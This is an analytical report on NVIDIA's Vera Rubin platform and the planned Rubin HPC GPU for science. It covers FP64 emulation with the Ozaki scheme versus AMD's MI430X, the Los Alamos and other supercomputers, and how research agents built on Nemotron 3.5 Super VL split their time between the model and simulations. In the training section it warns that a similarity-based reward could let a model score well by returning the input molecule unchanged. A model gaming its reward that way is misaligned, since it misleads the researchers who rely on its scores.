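Any early figure for Rubin HPC is best treated as provisional, because NVIDIA changed the Vera Rubin specifications after announcing them in January 2026. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that, for the 72-GPU rack, NVIDIA lowered memory bandwidth per GPU by 12.7% and NVLink speed by 16.7%, left arithmetic speed unchanged and raised ordinary network bandwidth.

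Memory bandwidth was cut more sharply in a smaller system with eight Rubin GPUs, from a total of 176 TB/s to 130 TB/s, or about 16 TB/s per GPU. This limits the sparse multiplication to 2.7 trillion operations per second on each GPU, 15% below the limit for the same GPU in the large rack. A laboratory should check the memory speed of the exact system it plans to buy.

NVIDIA planned four dies for Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, but has reportedly scaled the design back, according to TechSpot. That slightly weakens the case for a four-die Rubin HPC, though NVIDIA might still use the engineering work there.

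ServerNews warns that NVIDIA could change its plans for Rubin HPC, as it did for Rubin CPX, a GPU announced in September 2025 for processing long inputs to AI models. Some people go further and describe CPX as cancelled. NVIDIA has probably shelved it, since it is absent from the five kinds of rack that NVIDIA now lists for the Vera Rubin platform, while a different chip for running AI models, the Groq 3 LPX, has its own rack. That absence doesn't prove CPX was cancelled, but the precedent is still relevant because CPX was also a specialised member of the Rubin family that NVIDIA announced more than a year ahead.

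### The scientific systems it will join

NVIDIA already sells a version of the Vera Rubin platform for science. Its building block is the NVL4, which connects four Rubin GPUs by NVLink and attaches them to two Vera CPUs. NVIDIA claims up to four times the simulation performance of Grace Hopper, which combines a Grace CPU with an older GPU, but doesn't say whether it compared equal numbers of GPUs. Rubin has roughly four to five times the memory bandwidth of the GPU in Grace Hopper, so a fourfold speedup per GPU is plausible for memory-bound programs.

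Rubin HPC seems likely to use the same arrangement. ServerNews, citing NVIDIA's description, reports a node made of two "superchips", each with one Vera CPU and two Rubin HPC GPUs. The node would have more than 200,000 CUDA cores. It has the same total number of CPUs and GPUs as one NVL4, so the number of separate boards in a tray matters little to a buyer.

In June 2026 NVIDIA said that manufacturers would offer dense scientific systems with up to 144 Rubin GPUs per rack, the equivalent of 36 NVL4s. If those GPUs have the full 19.2 TB/s each, they compare with the Vera CPU rack as follows:

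| | Rack of 144 Rubin GPUs | Rack of 192 Vera CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak memory bandwidth | 2,765 TB/s, GPUs only | 230 TB/s |
| Memory | 41 TB on the GPUs, up to 108 TB on 72 CPUs | Up to 288 TB |

The GPU rack has twelve times the bandwidth of the CPU rack, so it is the better choice for memory-bound programs that already run well on GPUs. The CPU rack holds about seven times as much data in memory that its processors can access at full speed, and it is the only one of the two that suits programs nobody has moved to GPUs. Rubin HPC would widen the bandwidth gap without changing which programs suit each rack.

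Two of the best-known scientific machines built on Vera Rubin are Blue Lion and Doudna. HPE is building Blue Lion for the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. When the centre and NVIDIA presented the design in 2025, they expected the machine to open to researchers in early 2027 with about 30 times the computing power of SuperMUC-NG, the centre's existing system. Much of that increase comes from the change to GPUs, since SuperMUC-NG originally had only CPUs.

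Doudna is a Dell system for NERSC, the computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The plan in 2025 was to deliver it in late 2026 and for it to produce more than ten times the scientific output of Perlmutter, NERSC's current system. According to IT-Online, its uses include molecular dynamics, fusion energy, materials science, astronomy, and training and running AI models.

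Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has ordered three more systems from HPE, and for these there are processor counts. TechDefused's *Nvidia pushes agentic AI into supercomputing with Vera Rubin* gives the following:

| System | Rubin GPUs | Vera CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | 2,160 | 1,080 |
| Vision | 1,298 | 648 |
| Veritas | 576 | 288 |

The figure for Vision's GPUs should probably be 1,296, since the other two systems have exactly two GPUs per CPU. Mission is for national-security work and Vision for open research. At the current Rubin's limit of 3.2 trillion operations per second per GPU, Mission's GPUs together could do at most 6.9 quadrillion operations per second on the sparse multiplication, compared with an FP64 peak of 71 quadrillion. Communication between the GPUs would reduce the 6.9 quadrillion further.

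All five machines use the current Rubin GPU. Rubin HPC will arrive at least a year after Blue Lion is due to open, so its first customers are more likely to be centres that choose their next system in 2027 or later. Those centres will want to know its double-precision (FP64) speed as well as its memory bandwidth, especially because AMD is promoting a competing GPU with much stronger FP64 performance.

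## Double-precision arithmetic: dedicated circuits or emulation

AMD projects that its competing GPU, the MI430X, due in 2027, will perform up to 288 trillion double-precision (FP64) operations per second (288 teraflops), compared with 33 teraflops for NVIDIA's current Rubin. NVIDIA instead offers emulation, in which software builds an FP64 result from many low-precision calculations that AI chips do extremely fast. Emulation works well for multiplying large dense matrices but helps little with most other scientific code, so which chip is better depends on what a laboratory runs.

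### Why AI chips have less FP64

A supercomputing centre may run hundreds of FP64 programs on one machine. It can't make every owner rewrite their code, so it wants hardware that runs the existing programs quickly. FP64 speed also affects a machine's place in the TOP500 ranking, because the Linpack test uses FP64.

NVIDIA used to treat double-precision (FP64) speed as a selling point. In *Double-Precision Tensor Cores Speed High-Performance Computing*, it promoted the 19.5 teraflops of FP64 on the A100, its main data-centre GPU of 2020, which was more than double its predecessor's speed. Today AI customers buy most of the company's data-centre GPUs and have almost no use for FP64.

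FP64 circuits are also large. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits it handles. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, while a 16-bit floating-point number has 11. An FP64 multiplier is therefore about 23 times as big, so a designer can use the same space for many more AI operations.

GPUs have two kinds of arithmetic circuit. Vector units can run almost any calculation, whereas matrix units (NVIDIA's Tensor Cores) only multiply small blocks of matrices. The Hopper and Rubin figures below come from Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*, and those for the B200's own circuits from The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*. Two papers on opposite sides of the dispute give the same native speed for the B300. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*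 (2026) is by Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues at AMD, and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) is by Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN computing centre in Japan.

| GPU | FP64 vector, teraflops | FP64 matrix, teraflops | Emulated matrix, teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | 34 | 67 | None listed |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 40 | 40 | 150 |
| NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 1.3 | 1.3 | None listed |
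| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | No separate figure | 200 |
| AMD MI430X (projected) | 288 | No separate figure | None listed |

The figures of 200 teraflops for Rubin and 67 for Hopper measure different things, so they don't show a threefold gain. NVIDIA's own tests imply that Rubin's native matrix speed is about 32 teraflops, less than half of Hopper's.

NVIDIA cut FP64 performance heavily in the B300, a chip for AI. Rubin restores most of what the B300 lost. AMD made a similar cut in its MI455X for AI, which has only 5 teraflops of FP64. AMD sells a separate chip for science, the MI430X, much as NVIDIA plans to do with Rubin HPC.

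### Multiplying in slices

The usual method of emulation is the Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers. To multiply 1234 by 5678, a program can split them into (12, 34) and (56, 78) and multiply every pair:

| | 56 | 78 |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | 672 | 936 |
| **34** | 1,904 | 2,652 |

The 12 stands for 1,200 and the 56 for 5,600, so their product counts ten-thousands. The two mixed products count hundreds, and the last counts units:

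672 × 10,000 + (936 + 1,904) × 100 + 2,652 = 7,006,652

For matrices, the program works as follows:

1. It chooses a common scale for each row of the first matrix and each column of the second, based on the largest numbers there.
2. It cuts every number into slices of about eight bits. The leading slices form one matrix, the next slices another, and so on.
3. The matrix units multiply these small-number matrices. They add up the products as 32-bit integers, which have room for more than 100,000 products without any rounding.
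4. The program multiplies each result by its scale and adds the results together.

Seven slices of eight bits hold 56 bits, enough for an FP64 number's 53 bits and its sign. Multiplying each slice of one matrix by each slice of the other would take 49 matrix products, but the program can skip pairs that affect only the last digits. In the decimal example, leaving out 34 × 78 gives 7,004,000, which is 0.04% too low. In *Ozaki Scheme II*, Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura (2025) count k(k+1)/2 products for the original method with k slices, or 28 for seven slices. Doubling the slices from four to eight raises the count from 10 to 36, so it grows almost as fast as the square of the number of slices.

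Their newer method, Ozaki-II, uses remainders instead of slices. For example, with the divisors 3, 5 and 7, the number 8 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 1, and 11 leaves 2, 1 and 4. Multiplying the matching remainders, and taking the remainder again if the product is not smaller than the divisor, gives 1, 3 and 4. The only number from 0 to 104 with those remainders is 88, which is 8 × 11. With 8-bit integers, each divisor needs one matrix product, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of divisors.

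The number of products also depends on the low-precision format. INT8 is an 8-bit integer, and FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point number with fewer significant digits. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) gives the FP8 figures and the lower INT8 figure for Ozaki-II. The upper INT8 figure comes from Świrydowicz and colleagues.

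| Method | Matrix products for FP64 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original scheme, INT8 | 28 with seven slices |
| Original scheme, FP8 | 121 |
| Ozaki-II, INT8 | 14–16 |
| Ozaki-II, FP8 | 36 |

Emulation is faster only if the low-precision units are much faster than the FP64 units. The B200 can do 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second, 112.5 times its FP64 speed, so emulation that needs 16 INT8 products for each FP64 product can be at most about seven times faster. Splitting the numbers and reassembling the result take additional time. Rubin adds a 12-bit integer format that suits this work, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* (2026).

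### When values differ widely in size

FP64 stores a separate exponent with every number, but in the Ozaki scheme all the numbers in a row share one scale. Suppose a row contains 5,678 and 0.1234, and the program keeps two slices of two decimal digits. The scale has to fit 5,678, so the slices end at the units and 0.1234 becomes zero. The error is negligible if the other matrix multiplies both numbers by similar amounts, but if it multiplies 0.1234 by a million, the answer is short by 123,400. Two more slices would preserve 0.1234 but require more matrix products.

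Świrydowicz and colleagues tested this weakness with random 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. They multiplied each column of the first matrix by a random power of two and divided the matching row of the second by the same power. This leaves the exact product unchanged, and the native FP64 result didn't change either. The emulated results lost accuracy even with modest powers, and at about 2³⁴ (17 billion), the overall magnitude of the product began to drift.

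AMD's test used an open-source library with a fixed number of divisors, whereas NVIDIA's library, cuBLAS, checks the numbers first. *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* describes how the software picks enough bits to match FP64 accuracy, or runs the multiplication on the native circuits when emulation would not help. AMD's test therefore demonstrates a limit of the method, but not that cuBLAS returns wrong answers. This safeguard can slow programs down, because one that often falls back to the native circuits runs at up to 33 teraflops on Rubin and about 1 teraflop on a B300.

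AMD has also blamed ill-conditioned problems, in which a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the answer. In January, AMD's Nicholas Malaya said that emulation "starts to break down" on such problems in materials science and combustion, TechBriefly (2026) reports. But in the November paper, which Malaya co-wrote, emulation with enough divisors stayed equally close to the native result for matrices ranging from perfectly conditioned to extremely ill-conditioned. Malaya may still be right about some programs, because a full solver performs many steps after each multiplication, but the paper's evidence points to the spread of values as the problem.

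In the same paper, Ozaki-II emulation gave results identical to the last bit on one AMD and two NVIDIA GPUs, while native FP64 results differed between them. Identical results could make it easier for a laboratory to check a program after moving it to a new machine.

### How much faster emulation is

AMD and NVIDIA largely agree that emulation is faster than native FP64 for large dense matrices. NVIDIA (2026) measured up to 147 teraflops with Ozaki-II on its GB200, which uses Blackwell GPUs, and 175 on Rubin, or 3.9 and 5.5 times the native speeds. AMD's researchers measured 131 teraflops on a B200 with 16 INT8 divisors, or 3.65 times the native speed. On AMD's own MI355X, which has much faster FP64 circuits, the same method reached at most 2.1 times the native speed.

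Emulation is slower than native FP64 for small matrices because preparing the slices takes too large a share of the time. On the B200, native FP64 was more than three times as fast as emulation for matrices of 1,024 by 1,024. The two methods were nearly equal at 2,048, and emulation was twice as fast at 4,096. The survey *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that emulation will become memory-bound for small matrices, for example when a program processes them in batches. On the MI355X, going slightly past a matrix size that fits the hardware, such as from 4,096 to 4,097, reduced the speed of native FP64 by less than 5% but could reduce that of emulation by more than 25%.

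The largest speedups come from chips with hardly any FP64 hardware. AMD's researchers found that FP8 emulation on a GB300, which contains B300 GPUs, was 67 times as fast as the native circuits, but it reached 74 teraflops, only about twice the native speed of a B200. GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026) reports a higher ratio from ETH Zurich, also on a B300. For buyers, teraflops are a better basis for comparison than speedups, because slow native circuits inflate the ratio.

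Whole programs gain less than matrix multiplication alone. NVIDIA has published these results:

| Program | GPU | Speedup over native FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| CCSD, a quantum-chemistry method | Rubin | 2 times |
| CCSD | GB200 | 1.4 times |
| BerkeleyGW, materials science | Rubin | 6.6 times |
| BerkeleyGW | GB200 | 3.9 times |
| Quantum ESPRESSO, materials science | RTX PRO 6000 | 1.5 times |

If emulation made every matrix multiplication in the CCSD run on Rubin 5.5 times as fast and the whole run twice as fast, those multiplications originally took about 61% of the time. NVIDIA describes the CCSD gains as "end-to-end" but gives BerkeleyGW's 6.6-fold gain relative to native complex matrix multiplication, so that figure may apply to only part of the program. BerkeleyGW also benefits from a new algorithm that multiplies two complex matrices with two real multiplications instead of four.

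In an earlier BerkeleyGW test, NVIDIA found that emulation kept errors well within the accepted tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. Its library had automatically set more than 55 bits per number, although 55 were enough for that program and ran faster. In Quantum ESPRESSO, reducing the count to 39 bits raised the speedup from 1.5x to nearly 3x, and the output still agreed to 12 significant digits. Scientists who know how much error they can accept may gain a lot of speed by tuning the number of bits, but they have to check the results themselves.

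All these programs spend much of their time multiplying dense matrices. In NVIDIA's weather example, the ecTrans library multiplied matrices 2.4 times as fast, but that test emulated single precision (FP32), not double precision (FP64).

### Testing the two companies' arguments

At SC26, AMD argued that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific workloads and triples memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). The 10% figure seems to rest on the AMD paper's sample of eleven applications and benchmarks, only one of which (9%) was dominated by dense matrix multiplication. AMD chose the sample, which contains none of the programs in NVIDIA's table, and the figure counts programs rather than the hours they run. In January, Malaya gave a milder estimate, that 60% to 70% of workloads would gain little. AMD is right that most scientific programs can't benefit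 much, but the 10% figure is too uncertain to use in planning a particular centre.

The memory figure is accurate for a single multiplication. Two matrices of 40,960 by 40,960 and their product take 37.5 GB in FP64, and emulation with 16 divisors needs another 83 GB for its slices. But a program can reuse that space for its next multiplication, so if it keeps many matrices in memory and multiplies two at a time, its total memory use rises by much less than a factor of three.

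Defending emulation's accuracy, Dan Ernst, NVIDIA's senior director of supercomputing products, told The Register that it matches or exceeds that of the Tensor Core hardware, according to Gülen (2026). The published tests support his claim for dense matrix multiplication with suitable settings, but they don't resolve AMD's objection that most FP64 work isn't dense matrix multiplication.

Most of the 131 calculations AMD profiled on its current GPUs were memory-bound, which supports an argument often made for emulation, that most scientific programs are memory-bound and wouldn't use more FP64 circuits. But whether a calculation is memory-bound also depends on the chip. A program becomes compute-bound on Rubin at 33 ÷ 19.2, or about 1.7 operations per byte, by the roofline formula. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that roughly 50 of their 131 calculations would be compute-bound there. They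 used Rubin's original bandwidth of 22 TB/s, so the number may now be slightly lower.

A calculation that is compute-bound on Rubin can still run faster there than on the MI355X. At three operations per byte, the MI355X's 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth limits it to 24 teraflops, while Rubin can reach its FP64 limit of 33 teraflops. Rubin falls behind only above about four operations per byte.

The roofline formula also shows where the MI430X's extra circuits would help. AMD gives it 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth:

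| Calculation | Operations per byte | Rubin, teraflops | MI430X, teraflops | MI430X's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times vector | 0.17 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 times |
| Heated rod | 0.31 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.2 times |
| Moderate arithmetic | 5 | 33 | 117 | 3.5 times |
| Heavy arithmetic without matrices | 100 | 33 | 288 | 8.7 times |
| Large dense matrices | Over 100 | 175, emulated | 288 | 1.6 times |

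AMD's headline factor of 8.7 therefore applies only to programs that do a lot of arithmetic and can't use emulation. For memory-bound programs, the advantage is about 20% and comes from bandwidth. The case for native FP64 is strongest for the programs in between, which may do complicated chemistry or material physics in every cell, with plenty of arithmetic but no large matrices.

The last row compares a measurement with a theoretical peak, so it probably makes AMD look better than it should. Peddie (2026), in *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI*, calculates that AMD's Linpack projection is about 66% of the chip's peak, which would be 190 teraflops. AMD bases its projections on engineering models and preliminary targets, and the projections have changed since May, when AMD (2026) expected "more than 200" teraflops.

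Matsuoka proposes extending emulation well beyond dense matrices by expressing stencils and other common calculations as FP8 matrix operations. The slices would stay on the chip so that they don't add to memory traffic. RIKEN has chosen NVIDIA GPUs for its next supercomputer, so Matsuoka has a stake in the answer, as AMD's researchers do. So far, the evidence for the proposal comes from a performance model, not from measurements of complete programs.

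Even under this model, Matsuoka leaves multiplication of a sparse matrix by a vector to the native circuits, given the current overhead of conversion. The three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many turbulence and materials programs use, is also poorly suited to emulation. For a grid with 1,024 points along each side, Matsuoka estimates that it would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300, compared with 12.9 milliseconds if memory were the only limit. A scientific GPU therefore still needs some native FP64 circuits.

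### What Rubin HPC leaves undecided

NVIDIA's core count for Rubin HPC doesn't reveal its FP64 speed, because a chip can have very different numbers of FP32 and FP64 circuits. Rubin does 130 teraflops in FP32. At the same speed per core, 50,000 cores would do about 227. The FP64 speed then depends on which of NVIDIA's earlier chips the design resembles:

| FP64 share of FP32 speed | FP64 speed of Rubin HPC |
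|---|---|
| Half, as in Hopper | About 115 teraflops |
| A quarter, as in Rubin | About 57 teraflops |
| A sixtieth, as in the B300 | Under 4 teraflops |

The lowest figure, under 4 teraflops, is unlikely. If memory bandwidth grows in step with the cores, it could support about 5.6 teraflops on a sparse matrix, so a chip limited to the lowest figure would leave some bandwidth unused on the work NVIDIA is promoting. Even 115 teraflops would be well under half of AMD's projection for the MI430X. NVIDIA could exceed all three figures by giving FP64 more chip area than it did in Hopper.

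The speed of emulation is also unknown. It depends on the Tensor Cores, and if NVIDIA replaces some of them with CUDA cores, Rubin HPC could be slower than the current Rubin at multiplying large FP64 matrices. A quantum-chemistry group might then prefer the current Rubin. ServerNews writes that NVIDIA deliberately favours emulation over dedicated FP64 circuits on its AI accelerators, but that policy may not extend to a GPU for simulation.

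A centre that chooses a machine in 2027 will probably be able to test the MI430X but not Rubin HPC. It should ask NVIDIA for separate native vector, native matrix and emulated matrix speeds, and for the matrix size used to measure the emulated speed. It should also ask whether any Linpack score used emulation, since NVIDIA's version of the test has an optional emulation mode, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Nvidia and fp64?*. The centre can also measure how much time its own programs spend on large dense matrix multiplications. If the share is 20%, even infinitely fast emulation would make those programs only 1.25 times as fast.

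## How AI agents would use the hardware

An AI agent for research uses a language model, which normally runs on a GPU, and starts simulations, which run on whichever processor suits them. The simulations usually take much longer, so faster simulation hardware could help a great deal. But Nemotron for Science already runs on current machines, and nobody has published a result from its agents on a Vera CPU rack.

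### One research cycle

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to find a small molecule that binds tightly to a certain protein. The agent consists of a language model and a control program, which passes the model's commands to other software and returns the output. One cycle might look like this, with illustrative times:

| Step | What happens | Processor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | The model reads earlier results and suggests molecules | GPU | 5 minutes |
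| 2. Screen | Chemistry software rejects impossible or unsuitable molecules | CPU, or GPU for neural-network predictors | 15 minutes |
| 3. Prepare | The model writes the settings, and scripts place the atoms and check the files | GPU, then CPU | 10 minutes |
| 4. Simulate | A simulation program calculates how the molecule and the protein move | GPU if the program has a GPU version, otherwise CPU | 9 hours |
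| 5. Read | Analysis programs reduce the output to a few numbers, which the model interprets | CPU, then GPU | 25 minutes |
| 6. Choose | The model picks the next molecules or changes the method | GPU | 5 minutes |

Only about one of the ten hours is spent outside the simulation. The language model is active for about 15 minutes of that hour, and scripts and analysis programs take most of the rest.

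This chemist would probably not use the Vera rack, because GROMACS and other popular molecular-dynamics programs already run on GPUs. An engineer whose agent designs air ducts with the standard version of OpenFOAM would have more use for it. The cycle is the same, except that the agent proposes duct shapes instead of molecules.

NVIDIA sells software for the steps around the simulation. According to NVIDIA, its BioNeMo Agent Toolkit, a set of life-science tools, can help agents search chemical datasets, prepare inputs and launch reproducible workflows.

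A mistake in one of the short steps, such as writing a temperature in the wrong unit in step 3, can make the next nine hours of simulation useless. Even an agent that gets each of the five steps other than the simulation right 98% of the time would finish ten cycles without a mistake only about 36% of the time. A sensible agent therefore runs a trial of a few minutes before the full simulation.

Step 5 is safer when the agent works from numbers rather than pictures of graphs. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images, with three attempts at each. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them, or 64%. Models often answered incorrectly even after inspecting the image at length. A short analysis program can calculate the same quantity from the raw data in seconds on a CPU, and it gives the same answer every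 time.

### How much a faster simulation helps

The time for a cycle after an upgrade is:

new time = time for the other steps + (simulation time ÷ speedup)

If the simulation takes nine hours of a ten-hour cycle and new hardware doubles its speed, the cycle takes 1 + 9 ÷ 2 = 5.5 hours, making it 1.8 times as fast. With NVIDIA's OpenFOAM speedup of 1.9 times, the cycle would take 5.7 hours, making it 1.7 times as fast. The other hour remains however fast the simulation runs, so the whole cycle can never become more than ten times as fast.

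Doubling the speed of the language model instead would save seven and a half minutes, or about 1% of the cycle. For an agent like this, money spent on simulation hardware saves much more time than the same money spent on running the model faster.

Faster simulation matters less if the cycle includes a physical experiment. If a laboratory takes a week to make and test each molecule, the cycle lasts 178 hours, and doubling the simulation speed shortens it to 173.5 hours, a gain of less than 3%. Faster simulation can still help, but mainly by letting the agent screen more molecules before it sends one to the laboratory.

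### The model in Nemotron for Science

The language model in the package is Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which NVIDIA released in October 2026. VL stands for vision-language, and the model accepts images, documents and video as well as text. It is open, so a laboratory can download it, run it on its own machines and train it further. That matters to groups that can't send unpublished data to an outside company.

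According to NVIDIA (2026), the model has 120 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It uses only 12 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, splits much of the model into parts and uses a few for each token, so the model runs about as fast as a much smaller one.

NVIDIA compared the model with three others on 11 science tests, and it came first in seven. It scored 75.9 on ChemBench, a broad set of chemistry questions, but only 39 on ether0, where the answer usually has to be a molecule. The ether0 task is closer to what an agent does in step 1 of the cycle. NVIDIA chose the tests and the competitors, so the model's first place in seven tests is weaker evidence than its scores.

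General language models still tend to perform worse than specialist software on the central tasks of drug discovery. An agent can call that software instead, but it must know enough chemistry to choose a sensible tool and notice an absurd answer. NVIDIA's dataset and training recipes are meant to supply that knowledge.

### Training the model for one field

LitmusBench v0.2 contains nearly 50,000 questions about molecules, such as how well one dissolves or how the human body processes it. NVIDIA drew them from molecular properties and experimental drug-discovery data. According to NVIDIA's *Browse Environments*, a list of training tasks, software scored the previous version by extracting the short answer from the model's text and checking whether the number or true-or-false value matched. This automatic scoring makes a dataset usable for reinforcement learning, in which a model answers a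 huge number of questions and learns from the scores.

Laboratories can use LitmusBench for both training and testing. But if they train a model on one molecule and test it on a near-copy, a good score may only reflect memorization. Chemists usually avoid this by keeping whole families of similar molecules out of the training set.

NVIDIA's technical post on the recipes uses a different dataset, MetxBioDB, which records experimentally confirmed changes that molecules undergo in living things. The task is to predict what an enzyme turns a given molecule into. The molecules appear as SMILES strings, which represent atoms and bonds as text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. The liver enzyme alcohol dehydrogenase turns it into acetaldehyde, so the correct answer for that pair would be CC=O.

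The recipe in NVIDIA (2026) has these main steps:

1. The researcher starts with a file of experimental records, each pairing some inputs with a measured outcome.
2. A script turns every record into a question and an answer.
3. The researcher uses NeMo Gym, an NVIDIA library, to build an environment that presents the questions and scores the model's answers.
4. A second library, NeMo RL, adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
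5. The researcher measures the improvement by comparing the predicted molecules with the real ones.

In a typical version of step 4, the model answers the same question several times. If four answers score 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, their average is 0.5. Training then makes answers like the first two more likely and answers like the last two less likely.

The scores in NVIDIA's example depend on how similar the predicted molecule is to the correct one. A common measure is the Tanimoto coefficient, which divides the number of structural features that two molecules share by the number found in either. If one has 20 features, the other has 18, and they share 16, the result is 16 ÷ 22, or 0.73. Partial credit helps early in training, when few answers are exactly right. But an enzyme often changes only a few atoms, so a model could score well by returning the starting molecule unchanged. A laboratory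 that adapts the recipe should make sure its scoring doesn't reward this.

NVIDIA also describes an optional step before reinforcement learning. A stronger model, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, writes worked solutions, and Nemotron learns to imitate them. This gives reinforcement learning a better starting point.

In the drug-metabolism example, supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) improved accuracy by 12%, and reinforcement learning then improved it by a further 17%. It is unclear from NVIDIA's summary whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. A model that started with 40% of answers right would reach about 52% if they are relative and 69% if they are percentage points. Both gains were measured with outputs limited to 16,384 tokens, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its reasoning within that limit.

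On either reading, the result is a worthwhile improvement on one narrow task. The method should also work in other fields that have plenty of measured results and an automatic way to score answers. Edison Scientific, which NVIDIA names as an existing user of both libraries, uses them for Aviary, a collection of training environments in biology, chemistry and related subjects.

Many fields lack the data, however. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues argue in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that data now limits scientific AI models more than computing power does. They point out that MoleculeNet, one of the largest public collections for machine learning on molecules, has 1,500 to 450,000 labelled molecules per task after decades of experiments.

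### The first users

The most concrete result so far comes from Lila Sciences, which runs automated laboratories. Lila trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL further to design recipes for quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on their size. *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the model reached 61% accuracy. It beat OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra at a far lower cost per answer.

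24/7 Wall St. doesn't give GPT-6 Astra's score, the number of recipes in the test or the definition of a correct one. The definition matters most, since a model might earn a point for matching a published recipe, for choosing the right ingredients, or for a recipe that produced the intended crystals in the laboratory. Producing the crystals would be much more impressive. The number of recipes matters too, because a score of 61% on 100 of them would have a margin of error of about ten points.

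Lila's own data is a likely reason for the success. In June, Lila Sciences' *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit* (2026) described how the company trains reasoning models, including the earlier Nemotron 3, on results from automated laboratories. A model trained on relevant measurements should outperform a general one that never saw them. The result is good evidence for NVIDIA's approach of training an open model on a laboratory's own data. It has little bearing on Vera or Rubin HPC, since the advantage came from training, not faster simulation.

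Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany are building the model into their AI agents for drug discovery and other research. 24/7 Wall St. reports that RIKEN in Japan is doing the same. Two biotechnology companies, Terray Therapeutics and Therna, are also using or adapting the model. NVIDIA's list of uses across all the companies includes extracting chemical knowledge, planning experiments, and designing therapies and laboratory protocols. Planning an experiment is different from running a simulation, so some of these agents may need little simulation hardware.

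Jülich can start without Vera. Its main supercomputer, JUPITER, runs on Grace Hopper chips, as NVIDIA notes.

### Whether the agents need the new hardware

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL can run on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop computer for AI. The arithmetic shows why. NVIDIA offers the model in a four-bit format, in which 120 billion parameters take about 60 GB. A DGX Spark has 128 GB of memory. For each token, the computer has to read the 12 billion active parameters, or about 6 GB. The desktop's memory bandwidth is 273 GB/s, so the limit for a single conversation is:

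273 GB/s ÷ 6 GB per token = about 45 tokens per second

The actual speed may be lower, or higher if the model uses its ability to predict several tokens at once. At 45 tokens per second, the model can write about 40,000 tokens in 15 minutes, roughly the length of a short book, which should be enough for its share of the ten-hour cycle.

The same desktop would be idle for the rest of the cycle. If agents took turns using it, it could serve 40, each needing the model for 15 minutes in every ten hours. On average, 36 of the 40 would be waiting for a simulation. If each simulation filled one tray of eight Vera processors, the 36 would occupy one and a half racks. The real number of agents could easily be half or double this, but an agent of this kind would still need very little hardware for its model and a lot for its simulations.

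The model doesn't have to be near the simulation. In each cycle it sends an input file of perhaps a few kilobytes and gets back a short list of numbers, which any office network can handle. A laboratory could run Nemotron on an NVIDIA desktop and its simulations on an AMD supercomputer, or use a different company's model with a Vera rack. It could also run the model on Vera, where, by the same calculation, one processor's memory would allow up to about 200 tokens per second. Reading long documents takes far more arithmetic, so it would be much slower than on a GPU.

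The release dates also make a close pairing of Nemotron 3.5 with this hardware less likely. The Vera rack is due in early 2027, so customers can't yet have results from running agents on it. Hintze reports in *KI-Agenten auf Speed* that NVIDIA plans to release the next model, Nemotron 4 Super, at about the same time. By the time Rubin HPC arrives in 2028, Nemotron 3.5 will be at least one generation old.

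24/7 Wall St. gives a commercial reason for the joint launch, calling the dataset "effectively a loss leader", a free product that brings in customers for expensive ones. That seems a fair description of NVIDIA's interest. The package is still just as useful to a laboratory, which can take the free model and choose its simulation hardware on the merits.

### Mission and Vision

Two of the Los Alamos systems, Mission and Vision, will each have two Rubin GPUs for every Vera CPU. An agent on either system could run its language model on one GPU, a modern simulation on other GPUs and an older program on the CPUs.

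On the assumptions above, Mission's 1,080 CPUs could run 135 simulations at once, each on eight processors. Keeping all the CPUs busy would take 150 agents, which would need slightly less than the capacity of four DGX Sparks. A single Rubin GPU has about 70 times the memory bandwidth of a DGX Spark, so one of Mission's 2,160 GPUs could run the model for all of these agents. Nearly all the other GPUs would be free for simulations or for training AI models, which needs far more GPU time than running an agent.

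In practice, fewer than 135 simulations would fit, because some of the CPUs' time goes to managing the GPUs. A machine with this many GPUs would also be worth buying for simulation alone.

### Chip design on Vera

NVIDIA's own engineers provide the closest existing example of agents and Vera working together. In July 2026, NVIDIA revealed that it was running chip-design software on Vera to develop its next GPUs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026), two programs ran 1.5 times as fast in NVIDIA's early tests:

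- Synopsys VCS simulates a chip's logic. It feeds test inputs to a design and shows whether the outputs are right.
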